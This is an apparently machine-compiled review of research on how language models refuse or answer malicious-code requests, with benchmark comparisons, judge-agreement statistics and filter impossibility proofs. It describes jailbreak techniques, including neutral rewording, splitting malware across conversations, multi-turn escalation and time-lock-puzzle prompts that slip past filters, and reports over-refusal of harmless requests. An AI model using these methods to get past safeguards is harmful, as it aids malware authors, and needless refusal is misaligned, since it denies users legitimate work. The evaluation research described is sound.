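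A reframed request has no such disguise, so averages over many jailbreak methods are a poor guide to how models respond to it. Harmless wording, the method most like reframing, reduced o1's refusals from 70% to 53%, although the average for o1 seems to show that altering requests strengthened its refusals.

### Detailed requests

Li and colleagues found that models refused detailed requests for malware more often than general ones, which suggests that technical detail did not help to hide a harmful purpose. They divided their 320 original requirements into rough ones, which asked for a general kind of malicious program, such as a Trojan (malware that poses as something legitimate), and detailed ones, which specified particular features or vulnerabilities. On average, the 12 models refused 47.49% of the rough requirements and 66.70% of the detailed ones, and 11 of the 12 refused the detailed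 ones more often. The gap was widest for o1, which refused 44.09% of the rough requirements and 81.06% of the detailed ones.

The researchers also scored responses from 0 for a refusal to 4 for complete, well-developed code. Responses to rough requirements averaged 1.96, and responses to detailed ones averaged 1.24. Dividing each average by the share of requirements that the models answered gives about 3.7 in both cases. The models therefore helped about equally when they answered, and almost all of the difference between the averages came from refusals.

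This finding appears to conflict with RMCBench, in which models were less likely to refuse a description of a program's function than a request with an explicit label. The two results are compatible if refusals depend mainly on whether the alarming words remain. None of the 83 keywords appeared in RMCBench's functional descriptions, whereas a detailed requirement in MalwareBench could still contain openly malicious language, as the one about malicious websites did. A longer description like that gives a model both more evidence of the purpose and more suspicious words, so the experiment can't show which caused the extra refusals. The rough and detailed requirements were also for different programs, rather than two versions of the same request.

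Still, the result counts against the simplest version of the critics' argument, that models refuse mainly because they recognize a few notorious names. A request that did little more than name a type of malware was more likely to succeed than one that spelled out what the malware should do. This gives little reassurance about reframed requests, which describe the programming task in detail but don't mention the victim, because the experts who wrote MalwareBench's detailed requirements were not trying to conceal anything.

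### Harmful code with a neutral instruction

In two of RMCBench's tests, the user supplied malicious code and asked the model to fill in a missing part or translate the program into another programming language. The instruction was routine, but the researchers left enough of the original code to show its purpose. GPT-4 refused 8.90% of these requests, compared with 53.90% of the written requests.

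This seems to suggest that models respond more to suspicious descriptions than to harmful purposes, since they could have inferred the purpose from the code. Chen and colleagues suggest, among other explanations, that refusal training contains very little malicious code. Alternatively, the models may have been right to treat some of these requests as less serious. The missing passages averaged 3.8 lines, and the user already had the rest of the malware. The researchers counted any completion as harmful, even if the added lines were harmless by themselves. A model that judged each answer by how much it added to an attacker's abilities might therefore have allowed some of the completions.

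The translation results fit this explanation less well. Translating a complete malicious program generally provides more help than finishing a few lines, yet the models refused only 7.29% of translation requests, about half the rate for completion requests, and GPT-3.5 refused none.

Chen and colleagues also report that models refused less often as the supplied code grew longer, which they take as a sign that length distracts a model from safety. Their figures don't establish this, because the percentages for the six length ranges add up to 100% for each task. They show how refusals were distributed among the ranges, not how often models refused within each one. If the benchmark had fewer long prompts, the share of refusals would fall with length even if models refused long and short prompts equally often.

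### Openly worded requests that models answered

Alarming vocabulary doesn't guarantee a refusal. In *PentestEval*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured how well nine models could perform the stages of a penetration test. In one stage, the instructions openly asked for an exploit and supplied a known weakness, the target's address and the intended attack. The researchers saw only "a small number" of explicit safety refusals in the tasks that produced exploits. They recorded those refusals separately so they wouldn't count as a lack of skill.

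In RMCBench, by contrast, models refused requests to exploit vulnerabilities more often than any other type of request. The two benchmarks used different prompts and mostly different models, so the contrast has many possible explanations. The instructions in PentestEval may have drawn fewer refusals because they resemble a professional workflow, with structured data about the target and a defined result for each stage. The models might also have answered almost any version of the same request. Yang and colleagues used only one wording for each task because they were studying ability and not safeguards, so their refusal count can't distinguish between these explanations. It does show that words such as "exploit" and "attack" were not enough to make most of the models in PentestEval refuse.

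### Newer models

RMCBench, CIRCLE, MalwareBench and PentestEval all tested models from 2025 or earlier. The newest model that Golchin and Wetter single out, Gemini 3 Pro, is also from 2025. These refusal rates may not hold for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5, whose developers could learn from these published results and have made other changes to their safeguards.

The change in how OpenAI trains refusals could be especially relevant. A model that judges an answer by how much it would help an attacker should, in principle, treat two wordings of the same request alike, because both would produce the same program. Li and colleagues have published the requests in MalwareBench, so this prediction would be fairly easy to test once human readers had removed the rewordings that no longer reveal a harmful goal.

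## What malicious-code refusal rates measure

Models refused about 29% of the prompts in RMCBench and 61% of the original requirements in MalwareBench, while OpenAI's o4-mini refused 7.1% of the prompts in CIRCLE. Ranking or averaging these figures would be a mistake, because each depends on the mix of requests the researchers chose and on what they counted as a refusal. Both vary so much between studies that the same model could have a high refusal rate in one and a low rate in another.

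### Thirteen prompt sets

*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, a review by Young and Moody, lists 13 public prompt sets, released between 2023 and 2025, for testing whether models refuse to write malicious code. The sets contain between 100 and 12,662 prompts. If a model refuses about half of the requests, sampling error alone could move the result by roughly 10 percentage points either way with 100 prompts, but by less than one point with 12,662. But many of the prompts in CySecBench, the largest set, are probably close variants, because language models wrote them from a list of 657 malicious terms. Only about 10 of the 100 entries in JailbreakBench, a general test of jailbreaks, concern malware or hacking.

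Definitions of malicious code also differ between the sets. CIRCLE covers three ways of exhausting a computer's resources, CySecBench has ten types of attack, and a set called ASTRA has 41 families of techniques. AdvBench has no formal categories. These differences affect the results because models refuse some kinds of malware far more often than others, as MalwareBench showed for denial-of-service programs and programs that steal information.

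Most of the test sets send the model a single message. MOCHA instead spreads a malicious project over several turns of a conversation, which lowered one model's refusal rate by 54.1 points. RedCode tests code agents, which are models that can write files, run programs and act on the results. The agents it tested rejected risky operations less often when instructions were in ordinary language than when they were in code. RMCBench found the opposite for chatbots, which refused requests written in ordinary language more often than requests that supplied code.

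Young and Moody's review places figures side by side that measure different things. In CyberSecEval 2, a test suite from Meta, between 26% and 41% of prompt injections (text that tries to override a model's standing instructions) succeeded. The review converts this into a "refusal-equivalent" figure of 59% to 74%. But a model that ignores an injected instruction has not declined to write malware, so this figure shouldn't be compared with RMCBench's 29%.

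### Programs and explanations

Young and Moody's distinction between executable code and security knowledge also affects refusal rates. They label a request for a keylogger (a program that secretly records what a person types) as a code request, and a question about how keyloggers work as a knowledge request. If a test mixes the two, its overall refusal rate could be the same for a model that explains security but won't write malware and for one that does the reverse. The label depends on the form of the expected answer, not the verb in the request, so a request to "develop" a plan for stealing data counts as knowledge.

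Young and Moody built their prompt bank from the 17,175 prompts in RMCBench, MalwareBench, CySecBench and AdvBench. They removed duplicates, left out MalwareBench's jailbreak versions and kept only the CySecBench prompts with phrasing such as "write" or "create a script". Five models from five companies then labeled the remaining 3,133 prompts, and each prompt received the majority label. The finished bank has 1,554 code requests, with 388 knowledge requests from AdvBench for comparison.

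A model's overall refusal rate depends on the test's mix of knowledge and code requests. If a hypothetical model refuses 95% of knowledge requests and 40% of code requests, it would refuse 84% of requests on a test with 80% knowledge requests, but only 51% on a test with 20%. In general, the overall rate is wK + (1 − w)C, where K and C are the refusal rates for knowledge and code requests and w is the share of knowledge requests.

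Real prompt sets differ even more than this. The last column of the table applies the invented model's two rates to the mixtures that Young and Moody's judges found.

| Prompt set | Code requests | Knowledge requests | Invented model's overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMCBench | 473 | 0 | 40% |
| MalwareBench, original requirements | 320 | 0 | 40% |
| CySecBench, filtered | 695 | 1,125 | 74% |
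| AdvBench | 130 | 390 | 81% |

The mix of requests can also reverse how two models rank. A second invented model that refused 70% of both kinds of request would look much safer than the first on RMCBench and less safe on AdvBench. Someone worried mainly about malware should prefer the second model, but might not be able to tell that from an average over the sets.

How much this matters in practice depends on the gap between a model's refusal rates for knowledge requests and code requests. In their review, Young and Moody cite their own benchmark of 13 coding models, which was unpublished as of May 2026. The models refused nearly all knowledge requests but fewer code requests, with gaps of 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. Raising the share of knowledge requests from 20% to 80% would therefore add less than 3 points to one model's overall refusal rate and 43 points to another's. An October 2026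 search of one large preprint archive did not find the benchmark, though it may have appeared elsewhere. The review doesn't give the individual models' rates, so the range is difficult to check.

The gap may also partly reflect the subjects of the requests. All 388 knowledge requests come from AdvBench, which covers subjects such as terrorism and insider trading, whereas most of the code requests come from sets about malware and hacking. Models also refused almost all of AdvBench's requests until Golchin and Wetter removed the alarming wording. Comparing the 388 with the 129 code requests that the bank took from AdvBench would reduce this problem. Writing each request twice, once asking for a program and once asking for an explanation of how it works, would be better still.

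### Agreement between judges

None of the thirteen sets reports a Fleiss' kappa for its refusal labels. This statistic measures how much more often several judges agree than they would by chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement, the share of pairs of judges who give the same label, averaged over all the items. Five judges form ten pairs. All ten pairs agree if the judges are unanimous, six agree if the judges split four to one, and four agree if they split three to two. P_e is the agreement expected if the judges assigned labels at random but in the same overall proportions. With two labels, it equals p² + (1 − p)², where p is one label's share of the total. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

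Suppose that five judges label half of a model's answers as refusals, and that one judge dissents on a quarter of the answers. Observed agreement (P_o) is then 0.9, agreement expected by chance (P_e) is 0.5, and kappa is 0.8. Now suppose the model refuses almost everything, so that 95% of all labels are "refusal", and one judge still dissents on a quarter of the answers. P_o is still 0.9, but P_e rises to 0.905 and kappa falls to about −0.05. Kappa can therefore be very low for a model that refuses almost everything or almost nothing, even when the judges usually agree.

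This problem affects Young and Moody's own figures. For the 320 MalwareBench requirements, their first panel of judges had a kappa of 1.000 and a later panel had −0.006. Yet in the first case every judge labeled every prompt as code, and in the second 98.9% of pairs agreed. (Strictly, the formula gives zero divided by zero when every label is identical, so the 1.000 is a convention.)

For the first bank as a whole, kappa was 0.876, which is "almost perfect" on a widely used scale. This figure covers the 2,488 prompts that all five judges labeled successfully and excludes 645 on which at least one judge returned an error or an unreadable answer. The high value shows that the judges could consistently tell requests for programs from requests for explanations. It doesn't measure whether they would agree on which answers were refusals, so it doesn't provide the measure missing from the thirteen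 sets. No humans checked the labels, so a mistake shared by all five models could have gone unnoticed.

In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody (2026) expanded the bank to 6,675 prompts from eight sets, of which judges labeled 4,748 as code and 1,923 as knowledge. Agreement between judges was lower, with a kappa of 0.767. The old and new panels gave the same label to 94.45% of the 3,133 prompts in both banks. Young and Moody consider this evidence that the distinction between code and knowledge is real and not a product of particular judges. However, one model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, was on both panels, which weakens the evidence somewhat. Both panels also received the same instructions and eight worked examples, so some of the agreement may reflect clear instructions.

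A missing kappa matters most when a person or a model has to read an answer and decide whether it is a refusal, because judges may disagree. It matters less for RedCode and CIRCLE, which use automated checks of what happens when a program runs. A fixed rule will normally label the same result the same way every time, though it might still measure the wrong thing.

### Errors by automated judges

Young and Moody write in their review that none of the thirteen sets has human labels for checking an automated judge. MalwareBench is at least a partial exception. Li and colleagues had three experts label 300 responses as refusals or answers, then grade the answers for quality from 1 to 4. GPT-4o's labels matched the experts' exactly 67.67% of the time. The match rose to 80.33% when they merged the two lower grades into one and the two higher grades into another.

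GPT-4o matched experts on about 90% of refusal decisions, but even a judge that accurate can distort a refusal rate if most of its errors go in one direction. Li and colleagues report each judge's false negatives and false positives, apparently as percentages of all 300 answers, since these two figures and the percentage of matching decisions add up to 100%. In the table, a false negative is assumed to be an answer that the judge mistook for a refusal. This is consistent with the results, because the judge with the most false negatives also labeled the most answers as refusals.

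| Judge | Answers mistaken for refusals | Refusals mistaken for answers | Reported mean refusal rate, 29 models | Rough corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.33% | 3.00% | 45.05% | 41% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.67% | 1.33% | 63.20% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.00% | 10.00% | 40.68% | 48% |

The correction removes each judge's net error. GPT-4o mistook 22 answers for refusals and 9 refusals for answers, so it counted 13 refusals too many out of 300, or about 4 percentage points. The correction assumes that the 300 responses are typical of the full test, which may not be true. It reduces the spread between the judges from about 23 points to 8, which suggests that much of their disagreement was systematic. Averaging the three judges' uncorrected rates doesn't solve the problem, because GPT-4o-mini's errors raise the mean to 49.65%, which is higher than any of the corrected rates.

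The choice of judge also changes some models' measured refusal rates much more than others'. o1's rate was between 76% and 79% with all three judges. The rate for StarCoder, an older coding model, was 32% with GPT-4o as the judge and 74% with GPT-4o-mini. Qwen-Plus, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, had a higher refusal rate than StarCoder with GPT-4o as the judge but a lower one with GPT-4o-mini.

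StarCoder's poor answers may explain the difference. GPT-4o gave the answers StarCoder did produce an average score of about 1.4, on a scale where 1 means incoherent or irrelevant. A judge could easily treat an irrelevant reply as a refusal. If so, part of StarCoder's refusal rate measures its inability to answer, and a more capable model with the same refusal training would look less safe.

Content filters can also prevent a judge from labeling prompts. When Young and Moody's five judges labeled prompts for the larger bank, one ran through a service that blocked 123 of them under its content policy. AdvBench supplied 115 of the blocked prompts, which amounted to more than a fifth of that set. The other four judges reached a majority on all but four of the blocked prompts, but the kappa calculation had to exclude all 123. In a test with a single judge, the same filter could remove some of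 the most alarming material from the results.

Human labels are also imperfect. In a study by Movva, Koh and Pierson, GPT-4's ratings of the safety of conversations had a correlation of 0.59 with the reference ratings, compared with 0.51 for the median human rater. Young and Moody's review cites only the first number, as a warning about automated judges. Together, the two numbers look more like a warning against treating any one judge's labels as the truth, whether the judge is a person or a model.

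### Innocent requests that return scam links

One of the thirteen sets, Scam2Prompt, doesn't involve a malicious user. According to Young and Moody's review, Zhiyang Chen and colleagues started from known scam websites and had a language model write innocent-looking developer requests related to them. They used services such as Google Safe Browsing to identify scam links in the code that chatbots wrote in response, and kept the requests that produced such links. A developer who ran the code could connect to a scam site without knowing it.

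Refusing would be the wrong response here, because the user is a developer with a legitimate task and is the potential victim. The developer needs the same code without the bad link. Checking links before showing an answer might help, but training the model to recognize criminal intent would not, because the user has none.

The researchers selected the 1,559 requests in the set because each had produced scam links from all four models used to build it. Seven later models produced scam links for between 12.7% and 43.8% of the requests. Because of how the requests were selected, these rates probably overstate how often ordinary developers encounter the problem. They also don't directly measure how often a model would write malware for a criminal who hid the purpose.

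Young and Moody distinguish tests of refusal from tests of whether models write unsafe code in response to benign requests. Scam2Prompt seems to be the second kind, but they still include it in their review. It supplies 971 of the 4,748 code requests in their larger bank, about 20%. A model that refused every malicious request and answered every benign one would therefore have a refusal rate of only about 80%, while one that refused everything would score 100%. The bank lists each request's source, so researchers can leave these requests out.

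The judges labeled another 406 Scam2Prompt requests as "knowledge," although the original four models had produced code for every request in the set. The label describes what a request appears to ask for, so a study that classifies only the prompts would miss cases where a model answers a request for an explanation with a program.

### What a sound test would report

In a sound test, researchers would report separate refusal rates for code and knowledge requests, and for each category of malware, with the number of prompts behind each rate. Readers could then calculate the overall rate for any mix of requests, or compare two studies on the categories both cover. The researchers would also need to state whether they tested the model alone or the full service with its classifiers, and whether each request took one message or several.

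Human experts should label a random sample of answers from every model, since a judge that classifies o1's answers accurately may misclassify StarCoder's. Researchers could then report the judge's false positives and false negatives, and raw agreement alongside kappa. Young and Moody already report both agreement measures for request types in their larger bank, and the same measures would work for refusals. Irrelevant and broken answers need a separate category. Determining whether the remaining answers would work as malware requires running the code.

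In their review, Young and Moody recommend several other steps, including fixing the rules for choosing prompts before collecting them, using judges from several companies and adopting a common list of malware categories. They acknowledge that these are proposals, not findings, and that they cite their own prompt bank as a model for some of them. Fixing the rules in advance would make it harder to favor prompts that produce a striking result. A panel of judges would help less, because judges from different companies can still make the same kind of error.

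A test also needs harmless requests, since a model could otherwise get a perfect score by refusing everything. CyberSecEval 2 measures the share of benign security requests that a model declines because they resemble malicious ones. Researchers who reword requests should also report how many of the new versions human readers still recognized as malicious.

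## Why purpose is hard to infer from a request

A model may answer a reworded request for malware because developers never trained it to refuse that kind of wording, or because the request doesn't show what the program is for. More training can fix the first problem, at least in principle, but not the second, because the information the model needs isn't in the text.

### What refusal training covers

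A language model first learns from a large, varied collection of text, a stage called pretraining. It later learns which requests to refuse from a much smaller set of examples. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that many jailbreaks exploit this difference. Pretraining gives the model abilities that the refusal examples don't cover, and when a harmful request draws on one of them, the model may answer instead of refusing. They called this mismatched generalization.

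Their clearest evidence came from encoded text. They sent 32 harmful requests, based on the developers' own safety tests, to GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, two leading models of the time. GPT-4 answered 3% of the plain requests and Claude answered none. When they encoded the requests, GPT-4 answered 34% and Claude 38%. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% of the encoded requests, apparently because it couldn't read them, since 91% of its replies were unclear or off the subject. GPT-4 was capable enough to read the encoded requests, but its refusal training didn't cover them.

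Claude v1.3 also made the opposite error. It resisted every role-play attack in the study, but it also refused a harmless request in the same format. It had apparently learned to refuse that kind of role-play regardless of what was being requested.

These experiments show that a model can refuse a request in one form and answer it in another, but they don't show why. Wei and colleagues could not inspect commercial models' training data or inner workings, and they describe their support for the hypothesis as "indirect confirmation". They mention replacing sensitive words with synonyms as another example of mismatched generalization but did not test it separately.

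The hypothesis also needs an extra assumption to cover neutral wording. Encoded text resembles almost nothing in refusal training, whereas a reframed request closely resembles the ordinary programming questions that developers train a model to answer. If nearly every refusal example names a crime or a victim, and nearly every programming example is calm and technical, a model could do well in training by telling the two styles apart. It would then treat a reframed request as another programming question. This would help explain why removing alarming words reduced refusals in the experiments on wording. It would also fit the finding in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* that coding models refuse to explain malware more often than they refuse to write it. However, developers rarely publish their refusal examples, so outsiders can't check how narrow they are.

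Wei and colleagues offered a second explanation, competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to avoid harm, and some prompts make these aims conflict. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) places harmful requests disguised as educational questions in this group, although it describes the reasons for such failures as "insufficiently understood". Developers can fix a gap in coverage by adding calmly worded malware requests to the refusal examples, but if the problem is a conflict between aims, the extra examples will also make the model less willing to help with similar legitimate requests.

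### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Researchers can examine the internal workings of models whose developers publish them in full. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) did this with three small chat models, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, to test whether a model that answers a harmful request has failed to detect the harm.

As a model reads, it represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, known as a hidden state. The researchers examined the hidden state at the end of the user's instruction and again after the fixed markers that chat software adds before the model replies. At each point they calculated the average state for harmful requests that the model refused, μ_H, and for harmless requests that it answered, μ_B. They then scored other requests by comparing their hidden state h with both averages:

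s = cos(h, μ_H) − cos(h, μ_B)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A positive score means a request is closer to the refused harmful ones.

At the end of the instruction, the models' internal representations mostly grouped requests by whether they were harmful, even when a model went on to answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. After the chat markers, the representations instead grouped requests by whether the model would refuse them. Without the markers, Llama 3's refusal rate for openly harmful requests fell from 96% to 58.9%.

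This pattern could be a coincidence, so Zhao and colleagues altered the hidden states directly. They gave a model harmless requests and asked whether each could cause harm. It normally answered no, but began to answer yes when they shifted the hidden states in the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. When they used the direction that separates refused requests from answered ones, the model generally still answered no, although the same shift makes a model refuse harmless requests. This is good evidence that these models represent harm and refusal separately.

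A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it. In the experiments, some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal while the harm signal stayed high. But persuasive rewording, the technique in the study closest to reframing, sometimes also moved the harm signal to the harmless side.

The harm signal appears to detect more than alarming vocabulary, even though the harmful examples came from collections such as AdvBench, which rely heavily on it. The signal mostly classed harmless requests that can sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" the lights in a room, as harmless, even when the model refused them.

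Zhao and colleagues also turned the harm signal into a filter and compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier from Meta. The new filter caught 42% to 75% of the persuasive prompts that had got past each model, while Llama Guard caught 0% to 18%. On Qwen2, however, Llama Guard caught 91% of the prompts built from jailbreak templates, compared with 54% for the new filter.

These results suggest that developers could catch some harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by reading signals inside the model, as OpenAI's activation classifiers attempt to do. However, the tested models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial ones, and the requests covered many harms besides malware. The signals also depend on what the model has read, so a request that contains no evidence of harm would not produce one.

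### What the text leaves out

The problem in OpenAI's "my code" example also arises with networks. An administrator, a tester under contract and a thief could all type the same request for help finding weak points in a company's network. They differ in what they own, what they have agreed with the company and what they will do with the answer, but none of this has to appear in the request.

A standard rule of probability shows how much a text can reveal:

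odds of malice after reading = odds before reading × (share of malicious users who send this text ÷ share of legitimate users who send it)

If malicious and legitimate users are equally likely to send a text, reading it doesn't change the probability that the sender is malicious. A larger or better-trained model can estimate the two likelihoods more accurately, but it can't make them differ.

Anyone can claim to have permission, and trusting the claim gives criminals a reason to make it, which destroys its value as evidence of a legitimate purpose. Suppose, in an invented example, that half of legitimate testers mention their authorization and a tenth of criminals pretend to have it. The claim then divides the odds of malice by five, and a model would be right to give it some weight. But if criminals learn that the claim works and all of them add it, while honest testers keep their habits,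 the claim doubles the odds of malice. In the logs that Talos recovered, most attackers who got help had made such a claim.

Follow-up questions about who owns the system or what the contract allows would help somewhat, because a careless liar might contradict himself. A more careful liar would give a consistent story, and the chatbot can't contact the owner to check it. An uploaded contract could be forged or belong to someone else, so confirming permission requires evidence from outside the conversation.

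### Splitting a task into harmless-looking parts

A request for complete malware usually contains some evidence of purpose, since it has to describe functions such as a ransom demand. Task splitting removes much of that evidence. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, describe it in a general form. A prohibited result w consists of parts e₁ to eₙ and a structure S that combines them:

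w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

If a user requests each part of a piece of malware in a separate conversation, a filter can judge every part correctly and still not prevent the user from assembling the malware. The plan for combining the parts exists only in the user's head or notes, so the filter has no access to it. Making the filter better at judging single answers doesn't help, because each answer is acceptable by itself.

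Splitting a task into smaller parts makes each part harder to recognize as harmful, but it leaves more of the work to the user. Glukhov and colleagues give an extreme example. Any useful model will print single letters, so in theory a user could obtain any forbidden text one letter at a time, but the user would have to know the text already and would gain nothing. Splitting a task therefore tends to reduce uplift, and it should help a competent programmer more than a novice.

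Splitting a task within one conversation is different because the model can read the earlier requests and work out where they are heading. *MoCHA* (Zhou, Wahed and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 20 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, do so. The researchers started with explicit requests in 13 categories of malware and used a language model to split many of them into conversations of up to five requests. The same model labeled each turn by how suspicious the conversation had become, from benign to malicious.

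Refusal rates fell when the request was split across several messages. The largest drop was 54.1 percentage points, for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open coding model from Alibaba. GPT-4o's rate fell by 45 points. Averaged over the two main test sets, which mix single messages with split conversations, refusal rates ranged from 2.5% to 54.5%.

The drops probably overstate the effect of splitting alone. Half of the split conversations also used another jailbreak technique, and the test prompts were random samples, so the split and unsplit requests may have differed. Any help counted as a failure, including partial code and educational explanations, and nobody ran the code, so some of these failures may have given an attacker very little. In one respect the test was too easy for the models, because the researchers wrote each conversation in advance, while a real attacker can adapt to the replies.

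Even so, these failures are harder to excuse than those caused by missing information. Zhou and colleagues argue that a model should help while a conversation remains innocent and refuse once the malicious purpose becomes clear. Their training experiment suggests that models can learn this to some extent. They trained nine open models further on about 10,000 malicious prompts, including split conversations, mixed with 10,000 ordinary coding tasks. The average refusal rate of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B rose from 49% to 79.8%. Its refusal rate for logic bombs, programs that lie dormant until some event triggers them, rose from 38% to 71%, although the training data excluded that category. No model's average score on ordinary coding tests fell by more than four points, although scores on some individual tests fell further.

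The training also increased refusals on four test sets from other researchers, by "up to 32.4%" according to Zhou and colleagues. That figure is supposed to be the mean gain on one of the four sets, but the nine models' gains average 25.2 points. Dividing their total by seven instead of nine gives 32.4, so the published figure is probably an arithmetic error. The gains ranged from nothing for one model to 62 points for another. All four sets consist of single messages, so they show that the training made most of the models refuse more malware requests in general, but they don't test whether it would protect against other kinds of splitting. Ordinary coding tests also don't measure how many legitimate security requests the retrained models would refuse.

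More recent work suggests that the problem is not limited to malware or to older training methods. *TRACE* (October 2026) presents a method that trains models only on single messages to help them resist attacks spread over several turns. After this training, the study's two single-message attacks succeeded against one small model at most 0.1% of the time, while seven multi-turn attacks succeeded between 6.2% and 60.7% of the time. The rates were lower than with two rival training methods, but resistance to single-message attacks did not fully carry over to multi-turn attacks.

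Repetition may explain part of the gap. *TRACE* counts a multi-turn attack as successful if any turn succeeds, so a longer conversation gives the attacker more chances. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 2.7%, ten attempts raise the chance of success to about 24%, even if no attempt hides its purpose better than the others. A fair test of splitting a request across turns would allow the same number of attempts with whole requests.

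### Cisco's test of commercial models

The most extensive figures for recent commercial models come from Talos's parent company, Cisco, which sells security products for AI. Conley and Chang's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) compared single prompts with multi-turn attacks on 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. According to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe from multi-turn* (2026), they used 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. Depending on the model, single prompts succeeded 2.2% to 64.9% of the time and multi-turn attacks 7.9% to 88.3%.

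| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |

Five of the six models in the table did worse over several turns. The success rate fell for Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15 models, so SiliconANGLE is wrong to write that success rates climbed "across every model". There may be other exceptions, because DIGIT, a technology news site, gives the largest fall as 34.74 points for "Nova Lite", while the published rates for Nova 2 Lite imply a fall of about 26 points.

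The exceptions support the researchers' narrower conclusion, quoted by CFO Dive, that single-turn success is "not a reliable proxy" for what an adaptive attacker can achieve. Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast had almost the same single-turn success rate but finished at opposite ends of the multi-turn ranking. Grok's multi-turn success rate also fell from 88.3% to 43.5% with its reasoning mode on.

The figures are less informative about malware, because Cisco tested many kinds of prohibited content and the single-turn failures were concentrated in hate speech, profanity and specialized advice. Splitting a request into parts was only one of five families of multi-turn attack, which also included role-play and gradual escalation. Light paraphrase, a single-turn category close to reframing, succeeded 29.2% of the time by Cisco's weighted measure, but that figure also covers all subjects and all 15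 models.

Cisco has a commercial interest in the result. Conley and Chang conclude that "the security perimeter has to move outside the model", and Cisco's AI Defense product is meant to provide that kind of security. Someone without a commercial interest should replicate the measurements, though Cisco's interest is not a reason to dismiss them. The tested models also predate Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

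### Impossibility proofs and their assumptions

Several mathematical proofs rule out a perfect filter, each under particular assumptions. They do not show that filters are useless, and how far each proof applies to a chatbot depends on its assumptions.

The oldest result concerns programs rather than requests. In *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) argued that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it is a virus, meaning a program that spreads by infecting others. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that applies it to the program's own code and spreads only if the procedure classifies that code as harmless. Either classification would be wrong, so no such procedure can exist, and computer scientists call the question undecidable.

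The argument applies only to a detector that must give a definite, correct verdict on every program, including one built to contradict it. It doesn't cover a detector that sometimes makes mistakes or returns "unsure", and it doesn't show how often mistakes must occur. Evans (2017) writes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless". Antivirus companies have worked within this limit for decades.

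Glukhov and colleagues extended this reasoning to chatbots. They began with Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no general method can decide any nontrivial question about what programs do. One such question is whether a piece of code behaves maliciously, which a filter would have to decide. The researchers acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, or to answers of limited length, but they still see it as a sign of how hard the task is in practice.

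Their second proof does cover answers of limited length. Suppose that a user can tell the model to disguise its answer with a reversible code, and that the filter receives the disguised answer but not the code. Any harmless-looking text could then be a forbidden text disguised by some code. To block every disguised version of a forbidden text, the filter would have to block every answer, and the only alternative is to block none.

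Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their strict result doesn't hold for a filter that reads the user's instructions as well as the answer. They also left out filters that use signals from inside the model. OpenAI and Anthropic use classifiers that examine whole conversations, so the strict result doesn't cover their systems, though they remain vulnerable to task splitting. The proof also assumes that a text is forbidden whenever it could be a disguised version of something forbidden, however unlikely that is, whereas a practical filter would weigh the probabilities.

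Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, studied filters that have less computing time than the model they protect. Their main proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool that makes a message quick to hide but slow to recover. An attacker hides a harmful instruction in a puzzle that looks like an innocent prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and then follows the instruction. A filter with significantly less computing time can't solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

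The assumption about speed is realistic, because a company that checked every message with a filter as expensive as its best model would roughly double its costs. The rest of the construction is less realistic. The researchers proved that a model exists for which no such filter works, but they built that model for the purpose and concede that its behavior may be "contrived". A reworded request for malware contains no cryptographic puzzle, and a filter could process all of it quickly.

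Ball and colleagues also proved a result about filters that read answers, which holds even if the filter runs longer than the model. It assumes a malicious model and a standard of harm that neither the model nor the filter can consult directly. They defend such artificial cases by pointing out that attackers have exploited weaknesses that once looked purely theoretical. In 2016, one such flaw in programs on the Ethereum network led to the theft of more than $60 million. This is a fair reason to treat the result as a warning about determined attackers and untrustworthy models, but the result doesn't estimate how many ordinary criminals a filter would stop.

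In 2023, Wei and colleagues had argued for a related conclusion, without a proof, that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model because a weaker filter can't recognize a threat it can't understand. GPT-3.5 Turbo would have been a poor filter for GPT-4 because it couldn't read the encoded requests. Judging a reworded request depends less on the filter's ability to read it and more on what the filter knows about the user, so a more capable filter may help less.

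Despite these proofs, practical filters that miss some malware requests can still be useful because they can stop many others. A filter's usefulness depends on how many malicious requests it catches and how many legitimate ones it blocks. Glukhov and colleagues write that "risks can be mitigated", and they recommend established security measures such as monitoring users and controlling what each of them can access.

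### Rare offenders and false alarms

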